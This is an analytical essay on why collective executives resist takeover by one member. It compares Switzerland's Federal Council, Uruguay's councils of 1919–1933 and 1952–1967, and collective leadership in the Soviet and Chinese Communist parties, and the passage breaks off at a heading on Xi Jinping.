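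Somebody intercepted and decoded the telegram, and a Stockholm newspaper printed it on 16 June. The Allies and many French-speaking Swiss protested, and Hoffmann resigned within days. Parliament replaced him with Gustave Ador of Geneva, the president of the Red Cross, whom the Allies trusted.

Power had moved towards one member, though only in one field. Hoffmann's colleagues did not stop him, because they did not know what he was doing. Parliament could not have dismissed him. He resigned because the telegram became public and left him without support.

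### Emergency powers and wartime generals

On 3 August 1914, and again on 30 August 1939, parliament gave the council unlimited authority to protect the country's security and neutrality, although the constitution did not provide for this. The council could then make law by decree, without a referendum, and even depart from the constitution. It censored the press, rationed food and raised taxes. The federal income tax originated in one of these decrees.

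During the two world wars, power moved from parliament, the voters and the cantons to the Federal Council as a whole, and within it to the departments that ran the war economy. Edmund Schulthess, economics minister from 1912 to 1935, became especially influential, but he still needed his colleagues' votes. Parliament also went on meeting. During the Second World War it reviewed the council's decrees and filled its vacancies, including four in 1940. Decisions made under shared power could still be inhumane. In August 1942 the authorities closed the border to most civilian refugees and turned back thousands of people, many of them Jews.

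The council was slow to give up its wartime powers. In September 1949, more than four years after the war in Europe ended, 50.7 per cent of voters approved an initiative for a "return to direct democracy". The council and parliament had both opposed it, so parliament was a poor check on the council here, and voters had to overrule them. The initiative required a popular vote within a year on any urgent federal decree that departed from the constitution. The last wartime decrees lapsed at the end of 1952.

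The army could have been a greater danger. Switzerland has no general in peacetime. When it mobilises for war, parliament elects one, and only parliament can dismiss him. The council sets his task and decides how many troops to call up. Ulrich Wille, Switzerland's general in the First World War, raised the idea of joining the war on Germany's side in a 1915 letter to Hoffmann, but the council kept the country neutral.

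Henri Guisan, whom parliament elected general in 1939, came closer to having power of his own. In June 1940 he commanded about 450,000 men, and he soon became more popular than any councillor. He had secretly planned military cooperation with France without informing the full council, and in 1943 he met the SS officer Walter Schellenberg without its permission. The council's control over him was weaker in practice than in law. Still, he gave up his command in August 1945. His office ended with the mobilisation, most of his soldiers were civilians who wanted to go home, and his own restraint probably helped too.

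The present constitution allows the council to issue temporary emergency decrees. Since 2011 such a decree normally lapses after six months unless the council has sent parliament a bill to replace it. In March 2020 the council closed schools and most shops because of Covid-19, just after parliament ended its session early. Parliament later passed a Covid law, and voters approved it or its extensions in three referendums.

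The takeover of the failing bank Credit Suisse in March 2023 is a less reassuring example. The council arranged it over a weekend, using emergency decrees, and a six-member parliamentary delegation approved 109 billion francs in federal guarantees and loss cover. The larger house of parliament refused to approve this the following month, but its vote had no legal effect because the delegation had already committed the money.

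### The removal of Christoph Blocher

Blocher, a billionaire industrialist, had made the People's Party the largest in the country before he joined the council in 2004. As justice minister he still acted much like a party leader. He criticised Switzerland's anti-racism law while visiting Turkey, and a parliamentary committee objected to how he had pushed out the federal prosecutor. In October 2007 his party won 29 per cent of the vote after a campaign built around him.

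On 12 December, Blocher's opponents in parliament left his seat with his party but elected Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf to it, a more moderate member who had not been an official candidate. IamExpat's *Expat guide to the Federal Council elections in Switzerland* gives the margin as ten votes. Blocher left office at the end of the month.

Blocher had more personal support among voters than councillors usually have, but he held only one of the council's seven votes and never controlled it. His removal is therefore better evidence that parliament can remove a powerful politician than that it stopped a takeover. Party rivalry also played a part, and his opponents were lucky with the timing. If the quarrel had peaked a month later, they would have had to wait up to four years to remove him.

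The People's Party expelled Widmer-Schlumpf's cantonal branch for refusing to disown her. She and the party's other councillor, Samuel Schmid, joined the new Conservative Democrats, and the People's Party went into opposition. It returned to government in December 2008, when parliament elected Ueli Maurer by a single vote to replace Schmid, who had resigned. It regained its second seat after Widmer-Schlumpf retired in 2015. Even after removing the party's leader, parliament could not comfortably govern for long without the support of his voters.

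### Slowness, weak leadership and isolated departments

Critics often say that the Swiss government is slow. Voters put maternity insurance into the constitution in 1945, but mothers received the first payments only in 2005. A single president might not have been much faster, because voters rejected several versions in between. The rescue of Credit Suisse over a weekend in March 2023 also suggests that the seven councillors can act quickly when they have to.

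The charge of weak leadership is harder to dismiss, especially in foreign affairs, because other governments want to deal with one person. In July 2025 a phone call between that year's president, Karin Keller-Sutter, and Donald Trump went badly, and the United States imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods. Economics minister Guy Parmelin helped to negotiate it down to 15 per cent that November, after Swiss business leaders had also visited the White House. Swissinfo's *Guy Parmelin bows out after a remarkable final act* credits him with a connection to Trump's inner circle that Keller-Sutter lacked. The episode supports both critics and defenders of the council, since a president with little authority led the country into a crisis, but the council had a second negotiator who already held high office.

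Ministers who concentrate on their own departments may cause more harm than either. In 2009, when Libya was holding two Swiss businessmen, President Hans-Rudolf Merz flew there and, without the council's approval, signed an agreement that included an apology. The men did not come home until the following year. A parliamentary inquiry found that Merz had exceeded his powers and that the foreign ministry, without informing the council, had looked into ways of getting the men out. Another inquiry criticised Maurer, finance minister until 2022, for telling his colleagues too little about the trouble at Credit Suisse. Defenders of the system point out that each department can comment in writing on the others' proposals. This only helps if the responsible minister puts the matter before the council, which Hoffmann had not done either.

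Most attempts at reform have failed. In 1996 voters rejected a law that would have given the councillors more state secretaries to share their work. The council proposed a two-year presidency in 2010, but parliament did not want it. Plans to expand the council to nine members have come up repeatedly since the nineteenth century. Voters also rejected direct election of the councillors in 1900, 1942 and 2013, the last time by 76 per cent. Uruguay modelled its council on the Swiss one but had voters elect it.

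### The vacancy of December 2026

Parmelin, president for 2026, is leaving the council at the end of the year, and parliament is due to elect his successor on 9 December. He and Albert Rösti (environment and transport) hold the People's Party's two seats. Keller-Sutter (finance) and Ignazio Cassis (foreign affairs) are Liberals, and Élisabeth Baume-Schneider (home affairs) and Beat Jans (justice) are Social Democrats. Martin Pfister (defence) belongs to the Centre.

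By custom, a party with a vacant seat proposes a "ticket", usually of two candidates, and parliament picks one. The People's Party chose Thomas Aeschi and Michael Graber. La Télé's *Michael Graber (UDC) retire sa candidature au Conseil fédéral* (2026) reports objections from all sides that the ticket had no woman and no French-speaker, and that both men came from the party's hard line. Graber withdrew on 6 December, after videos of a violent family dispute in 2016 were published. He said he had defended his father from an axe attack and now wanted to protect his family's privacy. Faki, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wird die Wahl verschoben?* that this left Aeschi alone on the ticket three days before the vote.

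The Greens have nominated Delphine Klopfenstein Broggini after six rounds of voting, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Consiglio federale, contro il ticket UDC i Verdi candidano Klopfenstein Broggini* (2026). Social Democratic co-leader Mattea Meyer dashed the Greens' hopes of support in an interview with Erol, *SP-Co-Präsidentin Mattea Meyer* (2026), but said the People's Party had broken the understanding behind the ticket system.

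Parliament could ignore the ticket and elect another member of the People's Party, as it did in 2007, but the party now expels any member who accepts a seat without its nomination. Gut (2026) argues in *Bundesratswahl und „Zauberformel“* that this threat greatly reduces parliament's right to choose if it deters every suitable candidate. Fluri (2026) thinks, in *Ces fausses traditions qui biaisent l'élection d'un conseiller fédéral*, that the ticket custom gives some parties too much power. If they are right, the method parliament used against Blocher has become harder to repeat.

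The party formula is also in dispute. IamExpat's *Switzerland appoints the next Federal Council* notes that the Centre overtook the Liberals in parliamentary seats in 2023 but has one councillor to their two. The Centre wants a second after the 2027 elections, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Centre Party eyes another seat in government as 2027 elections loom* (2026). The Greens have never had a seat on the council. The parties disagree about which of them should share power, but none of the main ones is asking for a single chief executive.

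### Why no councillor has taken over

The most obvious explanation for the Federal Council's survival is that parliament fills every empty seat, as Rome's voters did when a consul died. Parliament has rarely refused anyone re-election, but councillors may behave well partly because it could refuse them. In the cantons, which offer a rough comparison, voters directly elect governments of five or seven equal members, and these councils have lasted too. Election by parliament is therefore probably not essential, as long as someone outside the council decides who sits on it.

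The federal government has helped cantons through political crises, but no higher authority can do the same for the Federal Council. In 1890 armed radicals overthrew the conservative government of Ticino and killed one of its members. Federal troops occupied the canton, which then adopted proportional representation.

Referendums explain why the parties share the council better than they explain why no member dominates it. Leonhard Neidhart, a Swiss political scientist, argued that governments brought in their opponents because any large group left outside could block laws in a referendum. His argument fits the liberals' decision in 1891. The 1949 vote checked the executive more directly. Such votes are an imperfect check because the council supplies voters with official information, which the Swiss Federal Audit Office found in 2026 to be sometimes biased or misleading.

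The militia army gives an ambitious politician few full-time soldiers to recruit. But citizen-soldiers sometimes obey unpopular orders, as they did in November 1918 when the council sent them against a general strike. Neutrality may have mattered more, because Swiss generals since 1848 have fought no foreign wars, and so none has come home with a victorious army that depended on him for land or plunder, as Caesar's did. Neutrality also depended partly on luck, since a German invasion in 1940 could have ended the council whatever its rules.

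The best explanation may be that the council has too little power to be worth seizing, though this partly restates the others. The cantons run most of the police and schools, and together with the municipalities they spend more than the federal government. A councillor who dominated the other six would still have to get laws through parliament and past the voters, and would find it hard to govern 26 cantons that refused to cooperate.

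## Uruguay's two experiments with a governing council

Uruguay divided executive power between a president and a council from 1919 until 1933, when the president overthrew the council. From 1952 to 1967 a council governed without a president, until voters abolished it. Both arrangements go back to José Batlle y Ordóñez, who was president from 1903 to 1907 and from 1911 to 1915. Between his terms he travelled in Europe and lived for some months in Switzerland, according to *El Consejo Nacional de Administración de la República Oriental del Uruguay (1919-1933)* (Ortega 2019).

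### Batlle's case against the presidency

Uruguay's two parties, the mostly urban Colorados and the more rural Nationals, began as armies in a civil war in 1836. Only eight of the 23 men who held the presidency in the country's first forty years had won it by constitutional means, as Chasquetti recounts in *Tres experimentos constitucionales*. The office was worth fighting for partly because the president appointed the chief of each department, who had great influence over elections. A president who chose these chiefs carefully could keep his party in power indefinitely. From 1872 an unwritten deal gave the Nationals four of the thirteen departments, but it lasted only as long as each president chose to honour it. Batlle, a Colorado, ended this kind of power-sharing when he won another civil war in 1904.

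Batlle later explained his proposal in his newspaper, *El Día*. He wrote that under the constitution of 1830, Uruguay always risked getting a president with bad intentions, who could use the office's extraordinary powers to set up a dictatorship. He also thought that a single all-powerful post made leading politicians bitter rivals and so caused wars and assassination attempts.

In March 1913 Batlle proposed to replace the president with a council of nine. Parliament would choose two members and the voters seven, with one of the seven seats coming up for election each year. His opponents pointed out that this would favor the party already in power. Chasquetti reckons that the Nationals would have had to win at least four elections in a row to gain a majority. Critics compared the plan to the long rule of Porfirio Díaz in Mexico, and many Colorados opposed it too.

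In July 1916 Uruguayans voted by secret ballot for the first time, to elect a convention that would write a new constitution, and Batlle's opponents won. Six months later they elected a parliament under the old rules, without a secret ballot, and his supporters won. Batlle also announced that he wanted to run for president again, which Ortega thinks made his opponents more willing to negotiate. Four politicians from each party worked out a compromise, and voters approved it in November 1917.

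### A president beside a council

Under the *Constitucion de la Republica* (1918), a president and a National Council of Administration shared executive power from March 1919. The president conducted foreign affairs, kept public order and commanded the army and navy. He appointed the ministers of foreign affairs, war and the interior. He served for four years and could not return to office for another eight.

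The council's nine members ran the rest of the government, including finance, education, public works, labour and health. They served for six years, and voters replaced three of them every two years. Two of the three seats went to the party that won the election and one to the runner-up. The council had to consult the president on budgets, taxes and foreign trade, and it needed six votes to override his objections. It proposed three candidates for each post of police chief, and the president chose one. Neither the president nor the council could dismiss the other, and parliament settled disputes about their powers.

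The council gave the Nationals a share of power that they could not win through the presidency. Their leader, Luis Alberto de Herrera, lost the presidential elections of 1922 and 1926 with 47 and 48 per cent of the vote, but in 1925 he became chairman of the council while a Colorado was president. The council was less successful at administration. Several former presidents sat on it, and they often preferred large political quarrels to routine business. Alliances kept shifting because the Colorado members belonged to rival factions and the country held 14 elections in 11 years.

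Chasquetti notes that the council mattered more when the president kept a low profile. After 1922, Batlle's followers backed presidential candidates with little ambition or personal following, but this informal safeguard weakened when Batlle died in 1929.

### Terra's coup

Gabriel Terra became president in March 1931 with the support of Batlle's followers, the Batllists, but soon fell out with them. The Depression had cut Uruguay's export earnings and put many people out of work. Terra blamed the council, which made economic policy, and complained of "too many administrations but no government". According to the US government's Country Studies, business groups that wanted lower taxes and less social legislation backed him. The Batllists wanted to abolish the presidency instead. After the 1932 elections they held six of the council's nine seats, so Terra had little hope of controlling it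 from within.

Terra had little hope of abolishing the council lawfully either, because a constitutional amendment needed two thirds of both chambers in two successive parliaments. Early in 1933 he proposed a referendum on the constitution, but his opponents in parliament blocked it. Terra then used emergency powers. He banned a Batllist meeting, had the police occupy the Batllists' local clubs and announced elections for an assembly to redraft the constitution. TIME magazine reported that the council protested and that parliament, after sitting all night, told him to undo everything he had done.

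On 31 March 1933 Terra dissolved parliament and the council and sent the police to arrest the nine councillors. They caught seven, another hid in the Argentine embassy, and former president Baltasar Brum killed himself. Terra's government censored the press and deported many opponents. *The March Revolution in Uruguay 1933* also records the assassination of another Batllist leader, Julio César Grauert.

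Terra consolidated power by force. Parliament, the outside arbiter, had ruled against him, but the police took their orders from him. His control of the police and army made the coup possible but does not explain its timing, because three presidents before him had held the same command for a total of twelve years without using it this way. Terra could also blame the Depression on the council, and he had an ally in Herrera, who brought most of the National Party with him.

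Terra had to reward Herrera for this support. The constitution of 1934 restored a single president but gave half the Senate and three ministries to the second party, which in practice meant Herrera's faction. Alfredo Baldomir, who succeeded Terra in 1938, quarrelled with Herrera and carried out a coup of his own in 1942, which opened the way for fully competitive elections. The economy recovered after 1933, but the encyclopedia article *Gabriel Terra* casts doubt on whether the coup hastened the recovery.

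### Nine members and no president

The Batllists returned to power in the 1940s and still wanted the council that Batlle had proposed. President Andrés Martínez Trueba, elected in 1950, negotiated it with Herrera, who had opposed the idea for decades. Herrera had concluded that his party could not win the presidency on its own, and he made clear to a colleague that he meant to take a share of his rivals' power.

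Some Colorados had an equally practical motive. Batlle's nephew Luis Batlle Berres had been a popular president from 1947 to 1951 and seemed likely to win again. He accused leaders of his own party of wanting a council in order to stop him. In December 1951 voters narrowly approved the change on a very low turnout. Martínez Trueba gave up the presidency the following March, after one year in office, and became the council's first chairman.

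The National Council of Government had nine members, who served four years and decided by simple majority. The leading list of the winning party took six seats, and the second party took three. The council appointed and dismissed the ministers. From 1955, the chair passed to a different member of the majority every year.

No member of this council ever took over the others' power. Batlle Berres was probably the member best placed to dominate it. In the election for the 1955 council, the Batllist list won all six majority seats, and he took the chair, which he handed to a colleague a year later. The Nationals won the next election, and in 1959 the Colorados, who had governed almost without a break since 1865, peacefully gave up their majority.

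Uruguay's council only partly resembled Switzerland's, though TIME's *Uruguay the Swiss Way* described the two countries as the only ones with such a government. Uruguay copied the group of equals, the rotating chair and the inclusion of more than one party. But Swiss councillors each run a department and are elected one by one by parliament, whereas Uruguay's councillors stood on party lists and left the ministries to others. The Swiss share seats among four parties by custom, while Uruguay's constitution divided them six to three whatever the margin of victory. Uruguay also lacked the referendums on laws that had pushed Swiss parties into sharing power. *Constitutional Reforms and Political Turnover in Uruguay* (Altman, Buquet and Luna, 2011) reports that it introduced them only in the constitution that abolished the council. Uruguay had nothing like Switzerland's powerful cantons either,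 so control of the central government mattered much more. *Collegiate Executives and Direct Democracy in Switzerland and Uruguay* concludes that similar institutions produced quite different results because the two countries used them in different circumstances.

### Stagnation and the charge of paralysis

The council's first years were prosperous, but from the mid-1950s the economy stopped growing. Uruguay relied largely on exporting wool and meat, for which foreign demand had weakened, and its protected industries had little room to expand at home. Output per head was lower in 1967 than in the mid-1950s. Prices rose by about 88 per cent in 1965. Strikes spread, and many people emigrated.

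Critics blamed the council for responding too slowly. The historian Benjamín Nahum, whom Chasquetti quotes, argues that exchange rates, budgets and financial policy needed quick or confidential decisions, but the council had to consult several political groups first, and by the time they agreed it was often too late. Chasquetti accepts much of this criticism and describes the council after 1959 as behaving more like a chamber of parliament than an executive.

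These delays probably had more to do with divisions within the majority than with the number of members. The Colorado majority of 1955 all came from one list, but the National majority of 1959 consisted of three followers of Herrera and three members of a rural movement, and the majority of 1963 was split four to two. Electoral law encouraged such alliances by letting factions share a list for the council while running separate lists for parliament. If two of the six refused to support a proposal, the remaining four needed a vote from the opposition. A president leading the same coalition could have acted without a vote in the executive, but would still have needed those factions to pass laws.

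The council could also make large decisions when its majority agreed. The National government began a major reform of the exchange-rate system in 1959 and signed an agreement with the International Monetary Fund the next year. These measures did not end the stagnation, so at least some of the failure lay in the policies or in the economy. The historian Lincoln Maiztegui calls the council an ideal scapegoat for a decline that governments of both parties had failed to stop.

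Voters rejected proposals to bring back a single president in 1958 and 1962. By 1966 almost every faction of the two main parties wanted one, and voters approved the change alongside that November's general election. The council was therefore replaced lawfully rather than through one member consolidating power. The new constitution also gave the president more power than presidents had held before 1952. If he declared a bill urgent, for example, it became law unless parliament acted in time. General Oscar Gestido, a Colorado, took office as president in March 1967.

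### Three coups and what they can prove

Gestido died in December 1967, and his vice-president, Jorge Pacheco Areco, succeeded him. Pacheco relied heavily on emergency powers against strikers and the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group that had formed while the council was in office. The next president, Juan María Bordaberry, dissolved parliament in June 1973 with the support of the armed forces. The generals removed him three years later, and the dictatorship lasted until 1985.

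| Period | Executive | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1933 | president beside a council of nine | coup by President Terra |
| 1934–1942 | president with a shared cabinet | coup by President Baldomir |
| 1943–1952 | president | vote of the people |
| 1952–1967 | council of nine | vote of the people |
| 1967–1973 | president | coup by President Bordaberry |

Two of the three coups happened when Uruguay had no governing council, and the full council ended peacefully, so this sequence does not fit well with the claim that councils cause democracies to collapse. The 1933 coup is harder to interpret because it came from a conflict between the two halves of the executive. Terra's supporters could say that the council had made the country ungovernable, the Batllists could reply that keeping a president had been the mistake, and both explanations fit.

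The council was not necessarily safer just because a president carried out every coup. A president can lead a coup only in a country that has one, and soldiers can overthrow a council too. The presidency of 1943 to 1952 also ended lawfully, in good economic times. Voters restored the office in 1966 during a crisis, so Gestido and his successors inherited the inflation, the strikes and the guerrillas. Prices rose by about 136 per cent in 1967, when the council governed for only two months. Nobody can know whether nine councillors would have resisted the generals in 1973 any better than Bordaberry did.

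Outside ratings of Uruguay's democracy give little sign that the form of the executive made much difference. The reference publisher EBSCO reports that a panel of experts rated Uruguay the most democratic country in Latin America in 1945 and 1950, when it had a president, and in 1955 and 1960, when it had a council. BTI now ranks it first of 137 countries for political transformation, again under a president.

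The most careful test is Altman's *Checking Executive Personalism* (2020), which used the synthetic control method. This method combines data from other countries into an artificial Uruguay that resembles the real one before a change of system, then compares the two afterwards. Altman found that the councils had no effect on Uruguay's level of democracy. This is good evidence that they did no great harm, but with only one country and two councils, the test could easily miss a smaller effect in either direction.

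## Collective leadership in the Soviet Union and China

In Switzerland and Uruguay, parliament or the voters decided who sat on the governing council. The Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China tolerated no rivals, so only other party members could check their leaders. In both countries a Politburo, a committee of seven to about 25 people, ran the party and through it the state. A larger Central Committee formally elected the Politburo and could dismiss its members, so in principle it could act as an outside arbiter. Its independence depended on who chose its members.

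### How Stalin outlasted Lenin's other heirs

Vladimir Lenin dominated the Politburo by prestige rather than by formal power over his colleagues. Strokes disabled him from 1922, and he died in January 1924. Among the men who took over, Leon Trotsky headed the army, Grigory Zinoviev ran the party in Leningrad and Lev Kamenev ran it in Moscow. Alexei Rykov headed the government, Mikhail Tomsky led the trade unions and Nikolai Bukharin edited the party newspaper, *Pravda*. Joseph Stalin had been general secretary of the party since April 1922.

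The general secretary's office assigned officials to posts across the country, although the job looked like routine administration. Provincial party secretaries had great influence over who went to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which in turn elected the Politburo and the general secretary. The historian Robert Daniels called this a "circular flow of power". The Central Committee, which was supposed to judge the Politburo, also grew from 27 full members in 1922 to 71 in 1927. This made room for people who owed their careers to Stalin, himself a Politburo member, and they gradually filled the committee.

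Stalin also had help from colleagues he later removed. Zinoviev and Kamenev feared Trotsky more than Stalin, and in May 1924 they helped persuade the Central Committee to keep Stalin although Lenin had left a note recommending his removal. When they turned against Stalin the next year, Bukharin took his side, and the party congress backed Stalin and Bukharin by 559 votes to 65. Zinoviev and Kamenev joined forces with Trotsky, but by the end of 1926 all three had lost their Politburo seats. Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky opposed Stalin's seizures of grain from the peasants, and by the end of 1930 they had lost their Politburo seats too.

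In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, Zinoviev and Kamenev should have refused to help Stalin, who would be able to remove them next. They may have underestimated him, as many did. Losing was also less final in the 1920s than it later became. The party expelled Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1927 but readmitted them the next year after they recanted. And Stalin's gains were hard to see, because each was only one more appointment. His rise is the main historical example in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), where Svolik develops his theory of leaders who gain power in small steps.

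### Personal rule and the fate of the Politburo

Stalin was clearly the strongest leader by 1930, but he did not yet ignore the others. Gill (2019), in *Dictators and Leadership*, distinguishes a predominant dictator, who is the most powerful member of the group but generally works through it, from a dominant one, who is stronger than all his colleagues combined and can override them whenever he likes. Gill classifies Stalin as predominant from 1930 to 1934 and dominant from then until his death in 1953.

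The Politburo's routines decayed in the same years. Its members were formally equal in rank, and the party normally listed them in alphabetical order. Wheatcroft notes a temporary break from this in February 1934 in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*. According to *Stalin as Prime Minister* (2019), the Politburo met seven or eight times a month in 1930, but in 1936 it never met more than once a month, and in three months it didn't meet at all. Small groups of leaders, including some who weren't Politburo members, made decisions informally and issued them as Politburo resolutions.

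Fewer meetings don't prove that the members had lost their influence, since a few busy ministers can also share power informally. The purges are much stronger evidence. The Central Committee was the only body that could lawfully have dismissed Stalin, and he destroyed most of it. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, told the party in 1956 that the authorities had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members elected in 1934.

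Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin recorded what happened to the 40 people appointed to the Politburo between 1919 and 1952, including candidate members, who had no vote.

| What had happened to them by the time Stalin was dead | Number |
|---|---|
| executed by decision of the Politburo | 17 |
| natural death, including Lenin and Stalin | 7 |
| suicide | 2 |
| death in prison soon after arrest | 1 |
| assassination | 1 |
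| still alive | 12 |

Eleven of the twelve survivors were still in office. These figures show that the Politburo was dangerous, but not that sharing power made it so. Nearly all the executions took place between 1936 and 1940, after Stalin had defeated his rivals. In the 1920s, when the members did share power, they removed one another from the Politburo without killing one another. Stalin was also behind most of the deaths, so they are far from 40 independent tests of a theory.

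### Fitting numbers to the Politburo

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin interpret three episodes in the record using the stable group whose members have 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 units of power, with Stalin holding 20. Any death makes the group unstable. Stalin can rule alone if a colleague dies, and the member with 10 loses power if Stalin dies.

They begin with the suicides of Tomsky in August 1936 and of Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, in February 1937, which they argue upset the balance and opened the way to the mass executions that followed. But the order of events suggests that the purge caused the suicides rather than the other way round. Tomsky had left the Politburo six years before his death, and he shot himself after Zinoviev and Kamenev, on trial for their lives, implicated him. Ordzhonikidze died within weeks of his own deputy's execution. And if Gill's dates are right, Stalin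 already outweighed all his colleagues together after 1934, before either suicide.

The second episode fits the model better. Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's favourites, died of heart failure in August 1948, after years in which the leaders had executed none of their own. Georgy Malenkov and Lavrentii Beria then moved against Zhdanov's protégés, and in 1950 the regime shot one of them, the Politburo member Nikolai Voznesensky. A death in the group did set off a purge, but the model implies that Stalin would then remove everyone, and most of the Politburo survived.

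The third and most persuasive episode is Beria's own fall, which matches what the model predicts for the member with 10. When Stalin died in March 1953, Beria took charge of a merged ministry controlling both the ordinary and the secret police. On 26 June his colleagues had him arrested at a meeting, with the help of Marshal Zhukov and other army officers, and a court sentenced him to death that December.

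But this result depends largely on setting Beria's power at 10. If it had been 13, he would have outweighed the other three, who have 12 between them, and the same model would have made him sole ruler. Beria controlled the secret police, so 13 is no less plausible than 10. The economists also chose their numbers knowing the outcome, and the real leadership in March 1953 had ten full members, while the model has four.

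The model also implies that the three survivors should have been safe together. But whichever leaders one counts as the three, Khrushchev had defeated most of his main partners within four years. He gained the power to do so through appointments, whereas the model treats power as fixed.

### 1957 and 1964: the Central Committee decides

After Stalin's death the leaders returned to sharing power and praised the arrangement in public. "Collectivity is the highest principle of party leadership", *Pravda* declared in May 1953. They left the post of general secretary vacant, and Malenkov headed the government. But in September they made Khrushchev first secretary, which was much the same job under another name, and he began to appoint provincial officials as Stalin had done.

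Writing in 1971, Wesson notes in *The USSR* how hard it was for a collective leadership to dismiss anyone. Between July 1953 and June 1957 the Presidium, as the party then called the Politburo, lost no members and gained only two. This caution protected Khrushchev's rivals, but also Khrushchev himself while he built up a following.

In June 1957 seven of the Presidium's eleven full members, led by Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, tried to remove Khrushchev as first secretary. Khrushchev replied that a Presidium majority was not enough and that only the Central Committee could dismiss him. Zhukov, now defence minister, sent military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow from the provinces. They met for a week, backed Khrushchev and expelled the three leaders of the revolt from the Presidium. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, Malenkov went to manage a power station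 in Kazakhstan, and Kaganovich went to manage a potash works in the Urals.

The Central Committee had overruled a majority of the executive, as an outside arbiter should be able to do. But it was hardly neutral, because Khrushchev had helped promote many of its members and had the army and the secret police on his side. Joseph Torigian argues that prestige, compromising material and control of armed men decided leadership struggles in the Soviet Union and China more than votes did. Khrushchev evidently thought the army mattered, since he dismissed Zhukov four months later.

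Khrushchev's own removal suggests that votes mattered too. He became premier as well as party leader in 1958 and consulted his colleagues less and less. New party rules in 1961 required at least a quarter of the Central Committee to be replaced at every regular election, which threatened the officials who had saved him. According to Wesson, only four other members of the Presidium formed after his victory were still there by October 1964, including Leonid Brezhnev and Mikhail Suslov. Brezhnev and others plotted with the head of the secret police, but they also sounded out Central Committee members in advance so that Khrushchev could not repeat his appeal of 1957. The Presidium told him to go, and the Central Committee approved his removal the next day. He was kept under watch in retirement but was not harmed.

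### Dividing the posts under Brezhnev

At the same meeting, the Central Committee decided that one person should no longer be both party leader and premier. Brezhnev became party leader and Alexei Kosygin premier, and Nikolai Podgorny became head of state in 1965. The political scientist T. H. Rigby, whom Wesson cites, believed that the leaders had also agreed to limit patronage, spread seats in the main party bodies among different interests and keep a balance among themselves. Rigby did not expect the balance to last.

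Brezhnev moved ahead of his colleagues slowly and with little cruelty. Podgorny, Yuri Andropov and Alexander Shelepin all left the party Secretariat, where appointments originated, but received other high posts and kept their places on the Politburo. In 1971 Wesson still thought Brezhnev "more leader than boss". In 1977 Brezhnev pushed Podgorny out and replaced him as head of state.

Yet Brezhnev never became premier, and neither did any later Soviet party leader. The two posts stayed separate until the party lost power in 1991, although Brezhnev's poor health from the mid-1970s gave him less reason to challenge the arrangement. He also left officials in their jobs, and they had little reason to remove him. As a result, the leadership aged, and the average age in the Politburo was about 70 by the early 1980s. Wesson had predicted this, arguing that a committee finds it hard to dismiss its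 own members.

Wesson saw a cycle in Soviet politics. After each leader's departure, collective rule lasted five to seven years and then gave way to one man, because no law defined anyone's powers and the early stages of a leader's rise were easy to overlook. He compared the system to a papacy without papal elections, in which the cardinals rule until one of them gains enough authority to become pope. The pattern is real but rests on three successions. Each new leader also dominated less than the one before, because his colleagues had learned something about the danger of one-man rule, though they could not remove it. Stalin had his defeated rivals shot, Khrushchev gave his rivals minor jobs, and Brezhnev needed thirteen years to remove Podgorny.

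### China's rules after Mao

China's leaders drew a similar lesson from Mao Zedong's personal rule. Mao had turned on one designated successor after another, and Deng Xiaoping, the most powerful leader after Mao's death in 1976, had twice lost his posts. In a speech in August 1980, Deng blamed the party's disasters largely on the concentration of power in individuals and on officials who stayed in office for life.

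The party abolished the post of chairman, which Mao had held, and told its committees to decide important matters collectively. The top committee was the Politburo Standing Committee, which has had between five and nine members, each usually in charge of a field such as the economy or party discipline. The general secretary could call its meetings but was supposed to have only one vote. The constitution of 1982 limited the state president and the premier to two consecutive five-year terms. Around the turn of the century, it became an unwritten rule that leaders aged 68 or over at the time of a party congress should retire.

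These rules left a large gap because neither of the posts that give China's leader power had a firm term limit. Those posts are general secretary of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The presidency itself carries little power.

The rules also did not bind the people who had made them. Deng was never general secretary, but he chaired the military commission until 1989, and a secret party decision of 1987 referred the most important questions to him. He and other veterans, most of them in their eighties, twice removed a general secretary. In January 1987 they joined an enlarged Politburo meeting that forced out Hu Yaobang. In 1989 they replaced Zhao Ziyang, who had opposed using martial law against the Tiananmen protesters, with Jiang Zemin. The Central Committee approved Zhao's removal only after the veterans had decided on it.

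### Were the elders the real check?

The political scientists Andrew Leber, Christopher Carothers and Matthew Reichert argue that such elders kept power shared. Atherton's *Archetypes of Autocracy* summarises their argument that a new leader is less likely to overturn power-sharing when an "old guard" of retired leaders can still supervise him. These retired leaders can act through their networks of loyal subordinates, provided that they trust one another enough to act together. On this account, China's arrangement held for over three decades and failed after 2012 because the old guard was too old and Hu Jintao, the outgoing leader, was unpopular and had little influence of his own. Xi Jinping's anti-corruption purges were, on the same account, a result of his power rather than its source.

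This explains why the same written rules restrained Xi's predecessors but not him. The elders' record fits the theory less well. They twice removed a general secretary who was weaker than they were, which shows that they could do so but not that they did it to protect collective rule. Deng himself made the final decisions for years. Jiang's retirement is also hard to explain with this theory. Deng died in 1997, after several other veterans, yet Jiang still gave up the party leadership in 2002, though he headed the military commission for two more years. One answer is that Deng had already picked Hu Jintao as the next leader, and too many careers depended on that choice for Jiang to undo it.

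Joseph Fewsmith, a specialist in Chinese politics, doubts that the rules were ever strong institutions. He thinks Jiang and Hu stepped aside because of the balance between factions at the time, and that nothing obliged the next leader to do the same. Susan Shirk puts more weight on the failings of collective leadership under Hu. The nine members of his Standing Committee ran their fields like private domains and failed to restrain one another, and corruption flourished. In early 2012 the fall of Bo Xilai, an ambitious Politburo member, exposed deep divisions at the top. Many senior figures may therefore have wanted a stronger leader and given Xi more power than they later thought safe.

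Xi's early moves fit all of these explanations to some degree. In November 2012 he received the party and military posts together, while Hu had waited two years for the military post. He then had the party investigate Zhou Yongkang, a retired member of the Standing Committee, and in 2015 a court sentenced Zhou to life in prison. The party had not prosecuted anyone of that rank since the years after Mao's death. Retired leaders could see what might happen to them, so the purges were probably a source of Xi's power as well as a result of it.

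### How Xi outgrew the rules

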